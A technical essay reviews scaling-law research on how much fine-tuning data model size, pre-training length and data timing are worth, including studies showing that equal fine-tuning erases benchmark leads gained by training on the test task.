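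Pre-training on more text was worth less than making the model larger. When Zhang and colleagues fully fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter models, they found exponents of 0.11 to 0.21 for the amount of pre-training text, so doubling the text is worth about as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by 2.3 to 2.6. They took the models with less pre-training from intermediate points in one long run, which they acknowledge is not ideal. They also tested only translation and summarisation, and expected that more creative writing might benefit more from large and varied pre-training data.

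The formula keeps these multipliers constant as the dataset grows. Testing whether this holds for real models requires learning curves from models of several sizes trained on the same data.

### Parallel learning curves

If two learning curves are parallel on logarithmic axes, the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere, and so is the data multiplier. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) looked for this pattern in data from customers of Baseten, where they work. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples from two tasks, which they labelled leasing and security. They used LoRA and made one pass through the data.

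Tripling the number of examples reduced the loss by about 20 per cent on the leasing task and 8 per cent on the security task, at all three model sizes. The larger models had lower losses throughout, but the benefit of extra examples depended much more on the task than on model size.

We can use these percentages to convert a lead in loss into extra data. If a power law without a floor describes the curves over this range, the exponents are about 0.20 for leasing and 0.076 for security. If model B's loss is 10 per cent higher than model A's with the same data, B needs 1.6 times as many leasing examples to match A, or 3.5 times as many security examples.

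If the curves stay parallel, these multipliers stay fixed. A developer using B who collects as much data as the leader therefore stays behind by the same factor, but the gap in loss narrows and may become too small for customers to notice.

The evidence for parallel curves is still thin. Each curve has three points and covers only a threefold range of data. Over that range, curves that level off at different floors could look parallel. O'Neill and colleagues call the experiment a local check, not a full scaling law. Their examples were also unusually clean, because they had a model revise each training answer until it passed the customer's evaluation. Noisier data might produce a smaller return.

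The T5 experiments covered a 64-fold range of data, and there the gap between models often changed. The table shows how far the 3-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 77-million-parameter one:

| Task | Lead with 32 examples | Lead with 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions on several passages) | 39.3 points | 20.1 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 31.0 | 42.5 |
| PIQA (choosing how to do a physical task) | 1.0 | 23.8 |

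On PIQA, where each question has two options, every model scored between 52 and 56 per cent with 32 examples, which is close to guessing. A trial with only 32 examples would therefore have found no lead worth converting into extra examples. With more examples, only the larger models improved much, and the smallest still scored 57.3 per cent after 2,048. Gaps in score can widen or narrow even when the multiplier is constant, but no fixed multiplier of ordinary size fits PIQA, because the smallest model hardly improves as examples are added.

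Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, trained models on recordings of brain activity and found that larger models gained more from additional recordings. But they varied the amount of pre-training data, not the number of labelled examples, and their largest model had only about 92 million parameters. The result isn't evidence against parallel curves in fine-tuned language models, but it is a reason to test for them in each field.

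The benefit of a larger model is also limited. With 5,000 examples and LoRA, O'Neill and colleagues fitted a curve of loss against model size that levelled off at 0.311 on leasing (interval 0.12 to 0.37). If this estimate is roughly right, even an extremely large model would need more than 5,000 examples to get below this loss. Size and data can therefore replace each other only over part of their range.

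"Size" needs a definition for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen3 with 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active per token, and found that its loss matched that of an ordinary model with about 8.5 billion. Across three such models, the best guide to this equivalent size was the geometric mean of the active and total counts, which is about 10 billion for this one. Using the total count would greatly overestimate how many labels the model saves.

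Comparing models from different families by loss is even riskier. When O'Neill and colleagues kept the model, dataset and fine-tuning method fixed, runs with lower loss generally scored better on the evaluations built with customers. But before fine-tuning, Meta's Llama models scored worse than Qwen3 models of similar size on some of the tasks despite having lower loss. Ranking models by a data multiplier calculated from loss could therefore put the worse model first.

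Measured by loss, repeated examples were also a poor substitute for new ones. With the same total amount of training, making fewer passes over 10,000 examples instead of more passes over 5,000 lowered loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16 per cent on average. Kopiczko and colleagues had found that repetition raised accuracy on mathematics and science tests, but it made loss worse in their experiments too. The results of the two studies are therefore consistent on loss, and the disagreement is over whether loss is the right thing to measure.

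### Undertrained, or too small

Huang and colleagues proposed a test of why a small model performs worse than a large one. If unlimited data would bring the small model's loss below the large model's current loss, the small model is merely undertrained. Otherwise, its loss has a floor that keeps it behind.

The 2022 law of Hoffmann and colleagues makes it possible to estimate where the boundary lies for pre-training. When a developer splits a computing budget in the best way between size and text, the data term in that law is α/β times the size term. A large model with N_L parameters then has a reducible loss of (1 + α/β)·A/N_L^α. A small model with N_S parameters and unlimited text has A/N_S^α. The two are equal when

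N_L/N_S = (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

With the exponents that Huang and colleagues quote, 0.46 for size and 0.51 for data, the ratio is about 4, so only a model more than a quarter of the large one's size could eventually catch up. The ratio is sensitive to the exponents, and would be about 10 if both were 0.3. It also moves towards 1 if the developer trains the large model for longer, because the large model then gets closer to its own floor, leaving less room for a smaller one to catch up.

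To tell whether a small model needs more labelled data or has reached its limit, one would have to extend its learning curve until it flattens. In the T5 results, the 800-million-parameter model still gained 2.9 points on BoolQ from the last fourfold increase in data, so it looks undertrained. On TriviaQA, its curve was flat from the start, well below the larger model's score with 32 examples. There it seems to have reached a limit, at least for training sets of up to 2,048 questions.

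A small model can have a floor even on a task it is able to represent. Huang and colleagues built 32 artificial tasks, each of which a network of any width they tested could learn separately. They then trained networks on all 32 mixed together, with some tasks much more common than others. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is a feature's strength multiplied by how often its task occurs.

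In an invented example, one task makes up 95 per cent of the data and another makes up 5 per cent. Each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's first feature has a utility of only 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore uses all four for the common task, however long it trains. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature.

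Huang and colleagues then asked how the larger network learns such a rare task. In a small network, the rare and common tasks use some of the same weights, so training on common examples undoes what the network learned from rare ones before the rare task appears again. This interference is weaker in a larger network because it has already learned the common tasks well enough that they produce only small updates. What it learns from the rare examples can therefore accumulate. To check this, they withheld the rare task for several steps and then supplied all the missed examples at once, which kept its overall frequency the same. Longer gaps hurt small networks much more than large ones.

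They repeated the test with OLMo, an open family of language models, at sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two made-up tasks, ordering 100 arbitrary tokens and adding on a number circle, into ordinary pre-training text at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions well, including on examples they had not seen. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the updates from ordinary text were nearly unrelated to the direction that improved the ordering task. In the 20-million-parameter model, those updates overlapped erratically with that direction, a sign of interference, although the measurements varied widely from batch to batch.

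This kind of floor depends on the mixture of training data. If the rare task becomes common, its features become more useful and a small model can learn them. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be more efficient than enlarging the model. Fine-tuning is the extreme case, because all the data concerns one task. A small model that failed to learn a task in pre-training may therefore still match a larger model after fine-tuning on a finite number of extra examples.

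The same reasoning may explain the difference between facts and strategies in the T5 experiments. Every BoolQ example trains the same skill, judging a yes-or-no question against a passage, so 128 examples make that skill very frequent in the training data. A TriviaQA training set makes trivia questions more frequent, but the facts in the test may not appear in any of its examples. The larger model does better because it retained more of the rare facts from its pre-training text. Huang and colleagues did not test stored facts or fine-tune their models on labelled questions, so the connection between the two studies is an inference.

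## When more pre-training stops replacing task data

A developer who has run out of task data can still pre-train for longer on general text. The number of labelled examples this replaces depends on how much of the task the model can learn from general text.

Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, proposed a formula with a separate constant for what pre-training can't teach. They pre-trained vision models on computer-generated images, which come already labeled, and then trained them on tasks with real images. If the synthetic images differ too much from real ones, adding more of them doesn't help. The formula was meant to show whether a developer should generate more images or change how they are generated. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied the formula to language models.

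### The transfer gap

L(p, f) = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E

L is the loss on held-out task data after fine-tuning, p is the number of pre-training steps, and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. A is a fitted constant, not model A from the complaints example, and α and β are not the exponents from the 2021 transfer law.

Inside the brackets, A·p^(−α) is the part of the difficulty that shrinks with more pre-training. G is the transfer gap, the part that remains after unlimited pre-training. The factor f^(−β) reduces both parts as task data increases. E is the irreducible loss.

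With unlimited pre-training, the formula becomes G·f^(−β) + E, which is an ordinary learning curve. Unless G is zero, the model still has to learn from task examples. Pre-training changes only the bracketed term, so all versions of a model share the same floor E and exponent β. The formula therefore assumes a fixed data multiplier between any two versions, whereas in the 2021 law the multiplier falls.

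### What a later checkpoint is worth

Barnett, of the research institute Epoch AI, used Pythia, a family of open language models released with checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. He took 15 checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, ending at step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the last checkpoint had trained on 300 billion. He fine-tuned every checkpoint on ten different amounts of data from each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs. He stopped each run when the loss on held-out data no longer improved.

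The datasets varied in how closely they resembled the Pile, the text collection used to pre-train Pythia. The Pile included the Enron emails, a large set of company correspondence. The mathematics papers and the statistics textbook were published after the Pile. The fictional encyclopedia contained biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote about characters in an invented world, using the output of a simulation. The fifth dataset was the genome of a house cat.

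| Dataset | A | G | α | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 284.8 | 2.570 | 0.730 | 0.123 | 0.538 |
| Mathematics papers | 318.0 | 0.166 | 0.756 | 0.059 | 1.758 |
| Statistics textbook | 177.3 | 1.305 | 0.627 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Enron emails | 181.5 | 0.595 | 0.611 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| Cat genome | 43.6 | 0.548 | 0.718 | 0.228 | 2.677 |

The exponent α varies little, while G and β vary a lot. Barnett took this to mean that pre-training makes a fairly consistent contribution across tasks, separate from the transfer gap.

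The paper sometimes describes p as a number of tokens, but the fitted values make sense only if p counts steps. If p counted tokens, its value at step 1,000 would be 2.1 billion, and the formula for the encyclopedia would give a pre-training term of about 0.00004. The remaining 142,000 steps could then barely improve the loss, but in the experiment they improved it considerably.

To compare two checkpoints, suppose the earlier one has had p1 steps of pre-training and the later one p2. They reach the same loss after fine-tuning on f1 and f2 examples. The floor E cancels, leaving

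(G + A·p1^(−α))·f1^(−β) = (G + A·p2^(−α))·f2^(−β)

and the data multiplier is

f1/f2 = ((G + A·p1^(−α)) / (G + A·p2^(−α)))^(1/β)

For the encyclopedia, the bracket is 4.41 at step 1,000 and 2.62 at step 143,000, a ratio of 1.68. Raising that to the power of 1/0.123 gives 69, so the early checkpoint needs about 69 times as much task data. With 10 units of fine-tuning data, the formula gives the final checkpoint a loss of 2.51, which the early one reaches with 690. (Barnett's paper calls these units data points in some places and tokens in others. The ratio is the same either way.)

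The next table gives this multiplier for all five datasets. Its last column compares the final checkpoint to a hypothetical model with unlimited pre-training.

| Dataset | Data step 1,000 needs to match step 143,000 | Data step 143,000 needs to match unlimited pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 69 times | 1.17 times |
| Mathematics papers | about 2 × 10^16 times | 40 times |
| Statistics textbook | 1,900 times | 1.8 times |
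| Enron emails | 13,000 times | 3.4 times |
| Cat genome | 6.5 times | 1.07 times |

On the encyclopedia, pre-training has almost stopped replacing task data by step 143,000. Doubling pre-training from 1,000 to 2,000 steps is worth having 4.4 times as much task data, but doubling it from 143,000 steps would be worth only about 6 per cent more data. Even unlimited pre-training would be worth only 17 per cent more, so a developer who wanted better biographies would gain more by collecting a fifth more of them.

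Most of the table's larger numbers are extrapolations. Barnett's largest fine-tuning set was 110 times the smallest, so no run could have confirmed a multiplier above 110. Only the figures for the encyclopedia and the cat genome are within that limit, and the encyclopedia's is only when the final checkpoint has very little data. The mathematics figure is unusable because β is so small. The last column also depends on the gap G, and Barnett's 95 per cent interval for G on the mathematics papers runs from 0.00 to 0.17. If the true gap is zero, pre-training on general text never stops replacing task data for those papers.

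The figure of 69 is imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for β on the encyclopedia is 0.096 to 0.151, which alone puts the multiplier between about 30 and 230. A proper interval would also let A, G, α and E vary. When Barnett tested how well formulas fitted to smaller runs predicted larger ones on this dataset, removing E made almost no difference to the error. The experiment therefore can't show whether the encyclopedia's learning curve has a floor, and whether the formula includes one affects β. The checkpoints also come from a single run, so they have the same learning-rate problem as other training curves.

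The transfer gap can be small even between very different kinds of data, so it doesn't simply measure the distance between them. Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome, because DNA sequences are nothing like English, but the fitted gap was among the smallest. He suggested that the genome has little structure for a model to learn, as its high floor of 2.677 indicates. Similarly, a model could learn to predict random digits as well as possible after seeing very few of them.

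The multipliers fit his original expectation better. They depend on G relative to the pre-training term, not on G alone. The genome has the smallest multiplier in both columns, so pre-training on text helped least there when measured in task data. But the genome results were the most erratic of the five, so this ranking is tentative.

Barnett also gives a formula for comparing a pre-trained model with an untrained one, but the printed version appears to be upside down, with A and G swapped in one place. It implies that an untrained network needs slightly fewer examples than a pre-trained one. His convention is to add one to the step count, so an untrained network has p = 1 and its bracket is simply G + A. If the pre-trained model uses f1 examples, the untrained network needs

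f2 = f1 · ((G + A) / (G + A·p^(−α)))^(1/β)

This algebra is correct, but it is no more useful with the fitted numbers. With 10 units of encyclopedia data, the law gives an untrained network a loss of about 217, whereas guessing evenly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The fit describes checkpoints that have already had some training, so it can't measure effective data transferred.

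### Dividing a budget between steps and examples

The law also shows how to divide money between pre-training and task data, a use Barnett explored with charts. Let s be the share of the bracket that pre-training can still remove, A·p^(−α) / (A·p^(−α) + G). A 1 per cent increase in steps lowers the reducible loss by about α·s per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in task data lowers it by about β per cent. The budget is best divided when the last dollar spent on each has the same effect, which happens when

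spending on task data / spending on pre-training = β / (α·s)

On the encyclopedia, s falls from 0.42 at step 1,000 to 0.019 at step 143,000, so the best split rises from about 40 cents of task data per dollar of pre-training to about 9 dollars. A large transfer gap makes s small sooner, which shifts the best split towards task data earlier.

This calculation assumes that the developer cares about only one task. General pre-training usually serves thousands of tasks and customers, who in effect share its cost, so a developer may reasonably continue it well past the point that any single task would justify. Barnett also tested only one model size. He speculated that larger models have smaller transfer gaps, so pre-training would keep replacing task data for longer, but he left this for others to test.

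### Models that learn less from later data

In Barnett's formula, more pre-training can stop helping, but it can never make a model worse. In some other experiments, pre-training has left a model less able to use the data that follows.

In the earliest of these cases, Hernandez and colleagues found in 2021 that pre-training could make small models worse at Python, an effect called ossification. Networks trained from scratch still beat the pre-trained models after the latter were fine-tuned on 10 or even 100 times as much Python as a network trained from scratch needs to get close to its best loss. The data-equivalent of pre-training was therefore negative.

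Hernandez and colleagues compared pre-training in this case to a bad starting point from which the network has trouble recovering. They said better tuning might have removed the problem and that large models might behave differently. The result doesn't contradict Barnett's, because his fine-tuning sets were tiny and ossification appeared only when fine-tuning data was plentiful.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, a later study, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used much smaller fine-tuning sets and much longer pre-training. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, to follow instructions, choosing the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. The base model improved throughout pre-training. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3 per cent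 worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on a test of following instructions, and about 2 per cent worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They attribute it to longer pre-training making a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. To test this, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models at different stages of pre-training. The noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it too can do more damage to the existing capabilities of a heavily trained model. At first the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so longer pre-training still helps. Later the sensitivity grows faster than the base model improves, and longer pre-training makes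 the fine-tuned model worse.

The public OLMo checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate was falling, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained new models of 15 to 90 million parameters, reducing the learning rate to zero at the end of each run. Their main results are for a 30-million-parameter model, with the learning rate tuned for each of six fine-tuning tasks. Very long pre-training eventually worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself for two of the six, both classification tasks, and worsened prediction of general web text for four. Most of the damage was therefore to abilities the model had before fine-tuning, and only the two classification results are direct evidence that task examples had become less useful.

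A lower learning rate protects older abilities by changing the weights less, but it can also prevent the model from learning the new task well. Liew and Kato found that longer training on web text slowed later learning from code and mathematics, which is broadly consistent with this, although they measured the effect on loss and not on instruction following.

These results can't be converted into a data multiplier for OLMo-1B because Springer and colleagues didn't vary the amount of instruction data. They did show that a stronger base model can perform worse than a weaker one after both are fine-tuned.

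### Putting the task data in earlier

These experiments kept the usual order, with general text first and task data last. Two studies from 2026 changed the order and found that an example's value depends on when the model trains on it.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by Christina Baek and colleagues at DatologyAI, a training-data company, compares two ways of training a model on specialist data. The three datasets covered symbolic music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens each. The usual method pre-trained a model on 200 billion tokens of general text and then fine-tuned it on the specialist data. The alternative replaced up to 5 per cent of the pre-training text with repeated passes over the specialist data, and then also fine-tuned on it. Both methods could repeat the data during fine-tuning for as long as the held-out loss improved, so the usual method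 was not limited to fewer passes.

| Specialist data | Reduction in loss from mixing early | Saving in pre-training tokens | Share of the gap to a 3B model closed by a 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The last column compares a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the specialist data early with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on it only in fine-tuning. The smaller model did better on proofs, came close on music, and stayed well behind on chemistry. The claim that training on specialist data early can substitute for a model three times larger therefore holds for one of the three subjects.

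The improvement seems to come from less overfitting. At a 5 per cent mix, the model sees the music about 33 times during pre-training, but the general text mixed in with it limits memorisation. In fine-tuning, the model trains only on music and begins to overfit after about five passes. A model that already knows some music needs less fine-tuning, so training can stop before it overfits much. Mixing general text back into the fine-tuning data, the method Kotha and Liang studied, helped the usual approach but did not close the gap.

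With only 3 or 30 million tokens of music, repeating them throughout a long pre-training run led to overfitting and could leave the model worse than the usual method. For the 30-million-token set, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pre-training worked better than mixing it in from the start. For the 3-million-token set, even adding it this late caused too much overfitting when music made up 1 per cent of the mix.

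The second study, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), found a benefit that an ordinary test would miss. Its models went through general pre-training, then specialist training on music, then further fine-tuning on chemistry. For some of them, pre-training also included part of the music data, but no more than once.

After the specialist stage, models that had been trained on music early and models that had not had nearly the same loss on held-out music. After the chemistry stage, the models trained on more music early had retained more of their ability to predict it. Two models that perform equally in a learning-curve experiment can therefore differ in how much they retain after the next round of training.

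In that comparison, the models with early exposure had also seen some music examples an extra time, so Feng and colleagues ran another version where each model saw every music example exactly once, either in pre-training or in the specialist stage. Moving examples into pre-training made the model worse at music immediately after the specialist stage but better after later training on chemistry. They concluded that the best split for retention is somewhere between putting all the examples early and all of them late. The value of the same examples therefore depends on whether the developer tests the model before or after it learns something else.

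Their explanation uses a simplified network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Without music data early in training, the network never forms separate features for music and later has to adapt features it also uses for general text. Chemistry training then changes those shared features. When music data is included early, the network forms some music features that chemistry training doesn't change. The result is for two-layer linear networks, so it suggests a possible mechanism for language models but doesn't show that they work this way.

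DatologyAI found that early exposure to specialist data improved performance immediately after fine-tuning, while Feng and colleagues found almost no immediate difference. This may be because DatologyAI's models could see the specialist data dozens of times in pre-training, while Feng and colleagues' models saw it at most once.

### Whether larger models escape

If these problems came from small models' limited capacity, they would matter little for the largest systems. Harwani and Zheng tested this idea in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (October 2026). They asked whether early training on one kind of data leaves a model with a lasting handicap on another kind, an effect they call primacy bias.

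The first experiments used small image-recognition networks. One group trained on randomly labelled images and then mainly on correctly labelled ones, while the other trained on correct labels from the start. Narrow networks that started with random labels never fully caught up, even after a second phase four times as long as the first. The difference almost disappeared in wide networks, which also tended to use different units for the two tasks, while narrow ones reused the same units. This suggests that spare capacity lets a network work around its early training.

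The language-model experiments were less encouraging. Harwani and Zheng trained models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more data. Each model received English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish in the first half of training, and mostly English in the second. At every size, the models that started with English finished with a lower loss on English than the others. Harwani and Zheng concluded that size protects a model only when it has more capacity than its data requires.

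That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The second half was three-quarters English, so the models that began with English saw about 2.3 times as much English overall, which may partly explain why they finished ahead. Harwani and Zheng say that each phase was largely long enough for the models to converge, but the billion-parameter model trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, far less than developers normally use for a model of that size. It seems more likely to have lacked data than capacity. A fairer comparison would add a model trained only on the second half, to show whether the earlier code or German did any harm.

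The proposed remedy has a similar problem. It replaces 30 per cent of all training updates with English that the model would otherwise see later. This lowered the billion-parameter models' loss on English and their average loss over both kinds of data. But it also raised the number of English updates by about half, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the timing of the English.

The other studies don't settle how model size affects overtraining either. Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in 7-billion-parameter models pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 2,500 at which overtraining began to harm OLMo-1B. If overtraining depends on that ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. DatologyAI found that the benefit of mixing in music data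 early grew as models went from 300 million to 3 billion parameters, probably because larger models memorise a small dataset more easily during fine-tuning. Larger size may therefore protect a model from overtraining while making memorisation worse, and none of these experiments tested models above 7 billion parameters.

Anyone reporting a data-equivalent should therefore say when in training the examples are added, because the same example can be worth different amounts at different stages. A set of 1,000 complaints of about 50 tokens each has only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than the 3 million that DatologyAI's models already overfitted, so the complaints belong in fine-tuning. A company with hundreds of millions of tokens of its own records may get more value from each record in pre-training, but it can't add them at that stage if it fine-tunes someone else's base model.

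## Whether the same fine-tuning data removes a model's lead

A company that includes its own records in pre-training gets a base model that has already trained on examples of the company's task. If that model beats a rival's, part of its lead comes from those extra examples. To measure that part, one can fine-tune both models on the same task data and compare them again.

### Newer models against older ones

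Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, ran this test on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters to study a practice they call training on the test task. Some developers mix instructions or question-and-answer templates into their pre-training text, and others choose the text by checking which mixture scores best on well-known tests. Both methods prepare a model for that kind of test, even if its training data contains no actual test questions.

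They used two tests, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, roughly when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. To compare the two groups at equal pre-training compute, they fitted

accuracy = α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·T + r

C is the compute used in pre-training, c is the logarithm of the compute at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. T is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

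They then fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data for each test. The MMLU data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and the GSM8K data consisted of about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. When they fitted the formula again, the lead nearly disappeared on both tests, and what remained was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

To check the explanation, they also created a lead on purpose. Using only the older models, they fine-tuned a copy of each for one pass and compared the copies with the originals. The copies were ahead by slightly more than the newer models had been. When they then fine-tuned both groups, this lead disappeared too.

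| Size of the gap, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, before fine-tuning | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies of older models and their originals | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Copies and originals after further equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead on MMLU was therefore equivalent to fewer than about 100,000 training questions, since one pass over that many raised the older models' scores by more than the 7.3 points they lacked. The lead also behaved more like a head start than a fixed multiplier on data, since a multiplier should have left some gap after both groups trained on the same data, unless the learning curves had already flattened.

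Much of the newer models' lead came from the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, are normally scored without showing the model the answer options. The tester checks which option the model gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning on the MMLU material reduced those leads to 1.4 and 0.9. Hiding the options on MMLU cut the newer models' lead to 0.8 points. So newer models were mostly better at picking a letter, with no noticeable advantage in knowledge. Memorised test questions are an unlikely cause, because the lead on ARC and HellaSwag appeared only when the options were lettered.

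The effect of the fine-tuning examples can also be expressed as an amount of pre-training compute. Before fine-tuning, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pre-training. After fine-tuning on 64,000 task examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰. For scoring above chance on this test, the examples were therefore equivalent to about 23 times as much pre-training.

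### What the MMLU and GSM8K results leave open

The comparison held compute equal, so it doesn't test leads that come from more compute. After fine-tuning, MMLU accuracy still rose with pre-training compute, and the fitted formula explained 99 per cent of the variation between models. This evidence suggests that a developer who gets ahead by using ten times as much pre-training compute would stay ahead after everyone had the same task data.

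Models with equal scores and equal training compute can also differ in running cost. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B after training with similar compute, but it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

The near-zero lead after fine-tuning is also an imprecise estimate, especially for GSM8K. In a related regression on the fine-tuned scores, the standard error was 3.2 points for GSM8K and 0.9 points for MMLU, so a true GSM8K lead of up to about 6 points would be compatible with the data.

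Fine-tuning models on the same data removed less of the lead on five harder tests. The models had been fine-tuned for MMLU or GSM8K and received no additional training data for these five tests.

| Test | Newer models' lead before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (harder MMLU, ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
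| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The leads on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that their fine-tuning data matched these benchmarks poorly, since most of its questions had four options and MMLU Pro's have ten. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. This supports their explanation for MMLU Pro, but they ran no such check on MATH Level 5.

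All the models date from before the second half of 2024, and all the tests have short, checkable answers. An additional 36 instruction-tuned and chat models gave similar results. The results show that newer models' scores on a few popular tests were poor evidence that they were better at writing software, holding a long conversation or carrying out a task with many steps, but they don't rule out that the models were better at these things.

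### Rankings that agree after fine-tuning

Two tests of the same skill may rank models differently because developers prepared for one and not the other. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) checked this with 61 models and 24 tests. (This is not the Zhang whose fine-tuning exponents appeared earlier.) They fine-tuned every model separately for each test, on up to 50,000 examples from that test's training set, and chose the best of three learning rates.

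They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ over all pairs of tests rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, this means two tests agreed on the order of 76 per cent of model pairs on average before fine-tuning and 88 per cent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests.

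One of the largest changes was on Natural Questions, which the models answered from memory. Its average agreement with the other tests rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have supplied the missing facts, because extra examples had done little for small T5 models on such questions. It probably taught every model how to output the facts it had already stored, so that the ranking then reflected how much each model had stored.

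Models still differed after fine-tuning on the same data. Zhang and colleagues found that one number per model accounted for 70 per cent of the variation across all the scores before fine-tuning and 86 per cent after. Among the Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74 to 93 per cent. This number was higher for models with more pre-training compute. Equal fine-tuning thus removed many of the models' particular strengths and weaknesses and left an overall difference that tracks compute.

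However, matching rankings reveal little about the size of the gaps between models, since the rankings would be the same if fine-tuning halved every gap. The selection of tests also favoured the method, because Zhang and colleagues dropped six for odd behaviour during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Different tests can fairly easily produce the same ranking of models that far apart, but a developer worried about a rival is usually comparing two that are close.

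Another result suggests that the remaining difference existed before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models by how well they predicted text from 2025, which was too recent for any of them to have trained on. This ranking agreed well with the task rankings after fine-tuning (τ of 0.78). For instruction-tuned models, which had already had some fine-tuning, the agreement was only 0.51.

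Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, found a much weaker connection. They pre-trained 108 small models, varying the batch size, learning rate and other settings, and fine-tuned them on Python code. A model's loss before fine-tuning did not reliably predict its loss afterwards. Their models had 4 to 75 million parameters, a much narrower range than in the ranking study, and some were deliberately trained with unsuitable settings. A large lead in general text prediction probably remains after fine-tuning, but a small one between similar models may not.

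### Fine-tuning with one labelled example

Even when models are fine-tuned on the same data, the choice of data can affect the comparison. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

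Their alternative, from March 2026, needs almost no labelled data. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which mainly teaches it the format. It then trains on the test questions without their answers. For each question it generates 32 answers, and those that match the most common one are rewarded. Using a different labelled question changed the MATH500 score by less than one point.

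To check whether training on the test questions without their answers inflates scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores were almost the same as with training on the test questions themselves.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, and to several versions that other groups had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results those versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After the same alignment, the lead had almost gone. An even larger change came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a fine-tuned version called Oat-Zero:

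| | Base model | Oat-Zero | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, published scores | 0.6 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| MATH500, after alignment | 40.5 | 46.3 | 5.8 |
| OlympiadBench, published scores | 0.1 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| OlympiadBench, after alignment | 9.6 | 12.5 | 2.9 |

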